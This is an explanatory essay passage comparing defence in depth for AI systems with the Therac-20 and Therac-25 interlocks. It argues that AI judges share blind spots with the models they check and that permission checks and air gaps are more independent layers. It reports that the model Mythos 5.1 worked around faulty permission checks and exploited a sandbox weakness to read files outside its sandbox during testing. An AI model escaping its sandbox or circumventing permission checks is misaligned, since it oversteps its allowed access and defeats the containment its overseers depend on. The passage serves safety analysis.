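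The analogy is also weaker because many of an AI system's outer layers are themselves AI systems. The Therac-20's circuits worked on a different principle from its program, so a programming error had no obvious way to defeat both. A classifier, like the model, learns from examples, so unusual wording may mislead both. In Yang's measurements, pairs of AI judges missed the same dangerous actions far more often than independent layers would have. This is a reason to include layers that don't depend on understanding a request, such as restricted accounts, permission checks and a missing network connection. These layers can have faults too, such as the broken permission checks that Mythos 5.1 worked around.

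The most basic objection is that few AI hazards depend on a condition as simple as the position of a turntable. An engineer could require that the Therac-25 never fire the X-ray-mode current unless the target and filter were in place, and three microswitches could measure the turntable's position. Nobody can write a similar rule for whether an answer about viruses will help a doctor or a terrorist, because that depends on who is asking and what they already know. Developers can't build a hardware interlock for this kind of hazard, so they have to rely on classifiers that sometimes make mistakes.

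Other AI hazards do have simple conditions, particularly when an agent acts on a computer. A developer can decide whether an agent may delete files, spend money or start other agents without permission checks. Software outside the model can enforce these rules whatever the model writes. The lesson about independent interlocks therefore applies much better to agents' actions than to chatbots' replies.

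Even then, a simple rule may depend on complicated software. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, but it exploited a weakness in the sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. A computer with no physical connection to the internet would come closer to the Therac-20's independent circuits, because an agent cannot create a physical connection by exploiting a software weakness.
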